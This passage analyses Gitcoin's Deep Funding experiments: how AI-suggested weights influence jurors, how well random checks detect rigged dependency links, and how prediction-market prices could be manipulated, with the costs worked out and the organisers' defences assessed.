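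The suggested answers and the project summaries both reflect the same ranking. Niemerg used Gasquez's weights to produce a suggested answer for each pair, and told the model to depart from it less than 10% of the time. The model that wrote the summaries also received each project's rank, with examples of how to vary its language according to the project's importance, so a juror who ignored the suggestion and read only the summary would still have picked up some of the ranking.

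This could distort the contest. Suppose a juror privately thinks the font project is twice as valuable as the mapping library, but the app suggests that the library is five times as valuable. If the juror moves halfway towards the suggestion on a logarithmic scale, they will answer that the library is 1.58 times as valuable. A model that copied the suggestion would then score the same as one that predicted the juror's private opinion perfectly, and it would score better if the juror moved any further.

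The risk is greater for dependencies, where maintainers start from a completed table and typically correct perhaps four to seven entries. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* expected most jurors to change only a few values and so based predictions mainly on the AI's weights. Another trained a program to predict only jurors' corrections, but the AI's weights and the rankings derived from them still accounted for 77% of the program's measured improvement. That contestant called the result "essentially a rank-calibrator".

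The maintainers still made real changes to the AI's weights. The organisers published the jury's weights for three repositories, which have 162 dependencies in total, and the first contestant measured a total error of 1.037 when using the AI's weights unchanged. The jury moved about 17% of the weight between dependencies if that figure is the sum over the three repositories, or about half if it is the average per repository.

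Some of the corrections reflect information that the models didn't have. A model from a contestant called Ash gave go-bip39, a library for creating keys, about 7% of the credit for Prysm, a program that helps run Ethereum. The jury gave it 0.02%. Ash attributes the difference to Prysm using the library only once, during the initial set-up. In another session, a maintainer raised a dependency's weight because of planned work that the AI had no information about.

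Because jurors see the AI's suggestions, their check is partly circular, and nobody has measured how much. The organisers could hide the suggestions from a random half of the jurors and compare the two groups, or record each juror's answer before showing the AI's. They could also use the trial's comparisons, which jurors made without AI help and which cover 44 of the same repositories.

### Asking for a factor or only a choice

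Gasquez thinks Deep Funding should stop asking jurors how much more valuable one project is than another, and ask only which is more valuable. He argues that the answers to "how much" depend on the order in which jurors see the questions, and that jurors use different scales, so one person's "ten times" may be another's "three times". Careless jurors can then have a disproportionate effect. In the pilot, the repository that holds Ethereum's improvement proposals received 30% of the weight, which jurors found unreasonable.

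The organisers kept the factor because they worry that choices alone would spread the money too evenly and reward teams for splitting a project. If the weights ran only from 0.5% to 2%, a team with a 2% project could split it into three ordinary-looking repositories at 1% each and collect 3%. With a factor, jurors can say that each piece is worth a third of the original.

Choices alone also don't determine amounts. If every juror slightly prefers the mapping library to the font project, the votes look the same as if they all thought it a thousand times better. To get round this, the organisers could fix the payment for each rank in advance and let jurors decide only the order, as Gasquez also suggests. Under Zipf's law, the second project gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. With 98 projects and $350,000, first place would be worth about $67,700 and second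 place $33,900, while the gap between 50th and 51st would be only $27. Jurors could no longer exaggerate how many times better one project is than another, but a mistake about the top two would cost someone nearly $34,000, and the organisers would have set that gap.

The organisers say a pilot with choices alone would be worth trying. They could also ask jurors for both and publish the weights each method produces.

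### What random checks can catch

Gitcoin describes the jury as spot-checking randomly selected links in a graph of roughly 40,000. Suppose somebody has rigged 100 of those links, and jurors check 240 at random, as many as the dependency judgements in GG24. Each check has a 0.25% chance of landing on a rigged link, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 100/40,000)^240 ≈ 45%

| Rigged links out of 40,000 | Chance that 240 checks hit at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
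|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | about 10,400 |
| 100 | 45% | about 1,180 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | about 120 |

A juror who checks a rigged weight may not notice that it's wrong. If jurors recognised a rigged weight 60% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 would fall to 30%. Jurors also disagree with each other so often that many honest weights will look wrong to them, so a suspicious weight isn't necessarily a rigged one.

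The same 240 checks are much better at measuring overall agreement. If a model matches the jurors' choices 60% of the time, a random sample of that size will usually estimate that rate to within about six percentage points, however large the graph is. But rigging 100 links out of 40,000 can change a model's overall agreement by at most a quarter of a percentage point, which is far too little for the sample to detect. A model could therefore get an excellent score and still contain a few very profitable rigged links.

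Random checks are more likely to catch rigged links in a smaller graph. The GG24 contest covered 3,677 dependency links, and 240 random checks would include at least one of 100 rigged links 99.9% of the time. But the actual judgements came from maintainers who agreed to take part, and each assessed a whole list, so they weren't a random sample of links. Repositories in the contest averaged 44 dependencies, so 240 judgements would cover only five or six of the 83 repositories. If someone had rigged the links of just one repository, five randomly chosen maintainers would have about a 6% chance of including that repository's maintainer.

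Yeung and colleagues propose targeted checks, prompted by volatile prices or a payment, which should catch more cheating than random ones. Because these checks concentrate on suspicious cases, they would give a poor estimate of how well the market agrees with jurors in general, so the organisers need both targeted and random checks.

### Whose values the jury carries

Jurors judge value to Ethereum, which is much narrower than benefit to people or absence of harm. Gitcoin explains that the original graph started from the programs that run Ethereum's network and extended two steps outwards, so a project could enter only if it was useful to those programs. Niemerg's AI weights used five criteria, including how much of a project would break without a package and how hard the package would be to replace. All five concern usefulness to the software, so a package that did its job well would score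 highly even if the job was harmful.

Mehta recruited most of the jurors through existing relationships, and Gasquez complains that nobody can be sure a secret pool is diverse. He wants jurors to be named publicly so that they can build a reputation, whereas Yeung and colleagues suggest keeping their identities secret. One compromise would be to publish the jurors' names and backgrounds after the market closes. Gasquez also suggests letting developers, funders and users each keep their own set of weights for the same graph. Funders could then choose among these sets.

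Contestants have already tried to learn the jury's preferences. The contestant who scored the seed repositories by hand kept widening the gaps between them, and the entry's score improved each time, until Solidity alone had about 37% of the weight. For dependencies, the contestant who relied on the AI's weights found that adding GitHub popularity made predictions worse, which is encouraging if Deep Funding is meant to reach code that donors overlook. The most useful addition was whether the same developers had worked on both the project and the dependency. Developers may help maintain the packages they need most, or jurors may favour the work of people they know, and data from three repositories aren't enough to tell which.

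A juror who thought a project harmful would have no clear way to say so. Skipping the comparison only removes that juror's opinion, and choosing the other project as more valuable could still leave the harmful one with a grant. An early version of Verdict asked for the least valuable repository, but Niemerg dropped the question because jurors found it uncomfortable and hard to answer. For the hypothetical DAO's trawler module, the organisers would need to ask separately whether anyone should fund it, and they might want a marine biologist on the jury as well as programmers.

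## What happened when Deep Funding allocated money

Since spring 2025, Deep Funding's organisers have tried their methods on three larger pots of money. In the first, models predicted what an ordinary Gitcoin round would pay. In a trial later that year, the winning model divided some money. In the GG24 round, market prices will determine how $350,000 is divided if the plan goes ahead.

### Predicting an ordinary round

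Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation offered $10,000 in prizes for predicting how GG23, Gitcoin's 23rd round, would split about $1.5 million. Contestants had only the 36 hours between the end of applications and the start of donations. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports 11 valid entries.

David Gasquez won with a root-mean-square error of 0.016. The next two entries scored 0.0173 and 0.018, and the last scored 0.034. The chief technology officer of Pond, which hosted the contest, said random guessing would score about 0.04. If an equal split would also have scored about 0.04, Gasquez's model explained about 84% of the variation in the grants (1 − (0.016/0.04)² = 0.84), and the last entry explained about 28%.

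An equal split is easy to beat, though. The models relied heavily on how many donors a project had attracted in past rounds, how much each had given, and how much attention the project was getting. Popular projects tend to stay popular, so a better test would have been whether the models beat simply repeating each project's share from the previous round. The retrospective doesn't include that comparison.

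Devansh Mehta, who posted the retrospective, suggests that organisers could pay out according to the winning model's list instead of the donors' result if fake accounts had distorted a round. But a model trained on past rounds also learns from any undetected cheating in them. Someone would also have to choose between the two lists, and according to the retrospective, there is no settled way to stop organisers from picking the one that favours people they know. One forum member said they had seen no demand for simulated rounds, and Mehta agreed that demand was the hard question.

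The contest didn't decide any grants, although Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* presented it as a completed round of Deep Funding. According to the article, Buterin liked that the project rewarded merit and used AI without removing human control, but thought it had a "stable era" feel because it assumed that many people would agree to put their money into one mechanism.

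### The trial with 45 repositories

The trial ended in late 2025. Jurors had compared 45 repositories in pairs, and the organisers used their answers to score a contest with 30 entries and to settle a prediction market. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the winning model's weights then determined each repository's share of the funds, which were distributed through Drips, a service that splits payments between software projects.

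In the market, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. The organisers had given ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit and three made a minor loss. The organisers don't mention the other two, and they call the result good news for a system that pays people for judging public goods accurately.

Much of that profit probably came from the organisers, who supplied about $44,000 for traders to bet against and got back about $38,000. Ignoring fees, the traders as a group gained the $6,000 difference. The organisers treat it as the price of better information, assuming that trading moved the weights closer to the jurors' answers. The traders' gain supports this a little, since the market paid out according to those answers. But contestants had access to 407 of the comparisons for training and public scoring. If traders could see these while the market was open, they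 already had more than half the answers.

Accounts differ on the number of comparisons. The organisers give a total of 700, but their published file has 628 rows. When a reader asked why the contest's data held only 407 comparisons, the organisers pointed to this file and said they were withholding more until the current contest ended. The withheld comparisons would account for the missing 72 if 700 is an exact count. The 407 comparisons were those available during the contest, and the other 221 published rows decided the final ranking. Niemerg's figure of about 650 presumably approximates the number of rows in the published file.

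A bigger inconsistency is that the same update calls GG24 the first time Deep Funding has distributed money. The most likely explanation is that the update now uses the name for the market version, in which prices set the weights, whereas a contest winner set them in the trial. If so, GG24 would be the first round in which market prices decide grants, but not the first in which a model did.

The update doesn't give the amount that the trial's winner divided. Deep Funding had promised on its Karma HQ page that the winner of the original contest would control $170,000. Buterin later committed $175,000 to GG24, and that sum could include some of the same money.

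### A model that decided who could take part

The trial's winning model also selected projects for GG24. The plan in *Gitcoin OSS Domain* had been for a committee to judge whether each repository was valuable to Ethereum.

The model cut the 201 new candidates to 80, and people then cut those to 53 by removing inactive projects and apps.

The organisers claim theirs was the first funding round to leave eligibility mainly to an algorithm. The model made 121 of the 148 rejections, but 45 of the 98 repositories in the round never had to pass its screening. Of those, 44 came from the trial and the other was Deep Funding's own.

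The order of the steps also left the round with fewer repositories. People removed inactive projects and apps only after the model had made its choices. The model chose 27 projects that broke the rules, and the organisers didn't replace them with the next ones on its list, so the round had 98 repositories out of a possible 128. If people had removed the ineligible projects first, the model could have chosen 80 from those that remained, and the round would have had 125, provided enough candidates qualified.

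A mistake at this stage is worse than a mistake about weights, because traders can buy an undervalued repository's token but can't bet on a repository that isn't in the market. The model had learned from comparisons among the 45 trial repositories, so its decisions also covered projects that no juror had compared. Nobody has published a check of how many of its 121 rejections jurors would have agreed with.

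At least one project, the Ethereum analytics dashboard Grow the Pie, received nothing because its code is split across three repositories and none scored well enough by itself to qualify. Yeung and colleagues had used the same project to explain why Ethereum needed Deep Funding, because another programme had paid it as much as it paid a guild representing all of Ethereum's core software. They may have been right that it was overpaid, but that would justify a smaller grant, not the loss of all funding. The organisers suggest letting projects group their repositories.

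For the next round, they are considering letting anyone nominate a repository by posting a bond, instead of using a model. The required bond would rise as nominations increased, and nominators could lose it if the market gave the project a low value. This would discourage weak nominations but also favour projects with money to spare.

### A market with few trades

When the organisers reported on the round, traders had traded only about $1,500 in the markets that will divide the $350,000. Prices were therefore still close to their opening levels, which came from AI models. Unless trading increases, those opening prices will in effect determine the grants.

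The prices also look too even. The leading repositories were Foundry, a developer tool, at 3.3% and go-ethereum at 3.1%. Under Zipf's law, which the organisers expect grants roughly to follow, the top project of 98 would receive about 19%. Contestants trying to predict the jury disagree widely about the programming language Solidity, according to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The organisers' baseline gives it 2.4%, one contestant 13.7%, and the contestant who scored the repositories by hand about 37%. Out of $350,000, those shares would give Solidity and its dependencies about $8,400, $48,000 or $130,000.

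This is harder to fix because a purchase moves the price more when there is less money to trade against. In a simple pool that keeps the product of its two holdings constant, a $200 purchase raises the price by 8% if the pool holds $5,000 in cash, but multiplies it by more than five if the pool holds $150. A repository with a 1% weight would gain about $290 from that purchase in the deep pool and over $15,000 in the shallow one, even though traders' beliefs about the project were the same. GG24's pools concentrate their money within a range of prices, so the figures would differ, but the organisers acknowledge the same problem.

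They want to try an automated market maker whose prices become harder to move as people trade more. They say no standard open-source version exists, and their comparison of the options came from a brief conversation with GPT. This design would keep a busy market steadier but do little for one that hardly anyone uses.

The plan for GG24 budgeted $80,000 to run the Deep Funding round, or 23% of the money it would give away. The quadratic round alongside it budgeted $25,000 for $200,000 in matching, or 12.5%. Of the $80,000, $30,000 was for traders to trade against, so part of the budget is recoverable. If the organisers get back the same proportion as in the trial, the cost falls to about $54,000, or 15%. These figures don't include the contests for model builders that the Ethereum Foundation paid for separately.

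### Still waiting for a result

The GG24 round doesn't appear to have settled or paid anyone. Gitcoin's summary of GG24 lists payments from several other rounds, but for Deep Funding it lists only the repositories and the jurors' evaluations. The organisers originally planned to divide the $350,000 when GG24 ended in the autumn of 2025, and to work out the dependencies' shares around the end of the year. They later moved the finish to the end of the next round, GG25. Contestants were still submitting models in April 2026, and Gitcoin has since changed its plans for grants, so the finish date is uncertain.

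Nobody can establish how accurate the GG24 models are until the organisers release the private judgements. Contestants have reported their own scores, mostly from public leaderboards, but these are hard to interpret without a baseline. The contestant who scored the seed repositories by hand reached 1.1930, which was better than the nearly equal weights the entry started with. Another contestant found that only 43 of the 98 repositories appeared in the public comparisons, and filled in the other 55 from projects of the same type.

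Scores from different contests aren't comparable either. An entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* reports a score of 0.004 on the final leaderboard of an earlier contest. That can't be the average squared error described above, because jurors contradicted each other too often for any set of weights to produce an error that low.

Predictions of originality scores are easier to check against a simple guess. One contestant sorted the repositories into five categories and adjusted the scores over 22 versions, which reduced the error from 0.2191 to 0.1521. Another contestant describes the measure as the average absolute error, so the best version missed by about 0.15 per repository on average. If jurors' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 every time would miss by 0.25 on average, and the model would be clearly better. If they were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9,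 guessing 0.6 would miss by 0.15, and the model would be no better than the guess. Some of the improvement could also come from fitting the public leaderboard, which the contestant checked repeatedly.

Two entries made no real predictions. Both describe elaborate software for turning comparisons into weights, but the comparisons came from placeholders based on a hash, a function that turns text into an arbitrary-looking number. One entry hashed each repository's address, which gave a project called Checkpointz an originality score of 0.731 and one called Act 0.284. Its author acknowledges that the hash stands in for a real model. Either entry would have made a good random baseline, but neither write-up includes a score.

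The organisers set aside $10,000 for write-ups, which a committee judges on quality. Working code and a clear explanation deserve some credit, but a polished write-up is little evidence that a model can predict anything. One contestant let an AI agent read the public leaderboard data and then make small final changes to the weights, and expected the result to be noisy.

### Whether manipulators lose money

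A project that inflates its own price loses money only if its trading loss exceeds the resulting increase in its grant. The organisers argue that it would lose money.

Suppose a project has a weight of 1%, which is also what the jurors will decide, and its developers buy its token until the price reaches 2%. If the higher price sets the grant, they gain 1% of $350,000, or $3,500. They paid 1.5 cents per token on average and get 1 cent back, so they lose a third of what they spent. The purchase is profitable if

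outlay ÷ 3 < $3,500

which means any outlay below $10,500. A project that passes half its grant to its dependencies gains only $1,750, so its limit is $5,250.

| Spent on tokens | Lost at settlement | Net result if the project keeps the whole increase | Net result if it keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | $150 | +$3,350 | +$1,600 |
| $5,250 | $1,750 | +$1,750 | $0 |
| $10,500 | $3,500 | $0 | −$1,750 |
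| $21,000 | $7,000 | −$3,500 | −$5,250 |

The first row is probably closest to GG24. A dollar buys one token for each project, so the $30,000 planned for the pools could supply at most 30,000 tokens of any one project. Buying all of them at an average of 1.5 cents would cost $450. The attack is therefore very profitable unless other people trade against it.

Traders have little reason to correct an inflated token price. A trader who doesn't already own the token has to buy a full set for a dollar and sell that token out of it. If the token sells for 1.5 cents and will pay 1 cent, the trader earns half a cent, while the rest of the dollar stays tied up in the other 97 tokens until the round ends. Reversing the whole attack would take about $30,000 and earn about $150. Traders who already hold the token can sell it without buying a set. Others might sell the remaining tokens too, but in thin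 markets that would push down those tokens' prices. If the project buys at the last minute, other traders may not have time to respond.

Subsidised traders are an even weaker defence. Seer, which hosts the market, lets traders who receive credits keep any profit and return only what is left if they lose. One contestant reported a subsidy of 200 in a dollar-based token. A trader could use it on a bet with a 30% chance of tripling the money and a 70% chance of losing it all. The bet turns $200 into $180 on average, but the trader makes an average profit of $120 because someone else bears the losses. A project's developers could use such a credit to raise the project's price at no risk to themselves.

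Under the round's original plan, traders would also have got their money back if jurors didn't evaluate a repository, but the repository's price would still have set its grant. With a 50% chance of evaluation, the expected loss would halve and the break-even outlay in the example would double to $21,000. The final design keeps a version of this refund for originality and dependencies.

### The power to overrule the market

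The organisers have kept a defence from the original plan that doesn't depend on other traders. If people suspect manipulation, jurors evaluate the repository and their judgement replaces the market's. Gitcoin's guide to the round extends this to prices that swing a lot, but its passages conflict on whether an evaluator's judgement or that of the round's operators takes precedence.

An override makes manipulation much less attractive, because the project loses money on its tokens and doesn't get the larger grant. But in the $450 example, the attacker still profits on average unless the organisers catch the attack about 96% of the time. The guide's example of manipulation, a model that gives every repository except one a weight of zero, would be easy to spot. A rise from 1% to 2% could easily reflect an honest trader's opinion, especially when a small purchase moves the price so far.

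Under the plan, Conor Svenson would advise which repositories were overweighted and needed a jury evaluation, vet applicants and help select jurors. He later joined the committee that accepts or rejects jurors' answers. If the organisers use the override often, the grants will depend heavily on a few people's judgement, which Deep Funding was supposed to avoid, but if they rarely use it, a project with a few hundred dollars has a good chance of getting away with a larger grant.

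### What the money may be used for

The GG24 plan listed ethical standards only for the quadratic round. These were much the same as in GG22 and banned manipulation outright, whereas Deep Funding's organisers describe manipulation as extra profit for traders.

The plan for Deep Funding required projects to have a recognised open-source licence and to be valuable to Ethereum's base layer or to people building on it. It excluded apps, and Gitcoin's baseline rules for GG24 also applied. The closest thing to a rule about purpose was therefore that projects had to be useful to Ethereum. The organisers enforced this through the model's ranking and by removing projects that called themselves apps, so an app that called itself infrastructure might have stayed in. They mention no check for harm.

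The rules also don't restrict how recipients spend their grants. A developer whose mapping library qualified could spend the money on the trawler module, for example. The organisers would like to see tools that let a repository's contributors manage its money together. For now, they mainly want to find out how many of the roughly 3,000 repositories due a payment will claim it.
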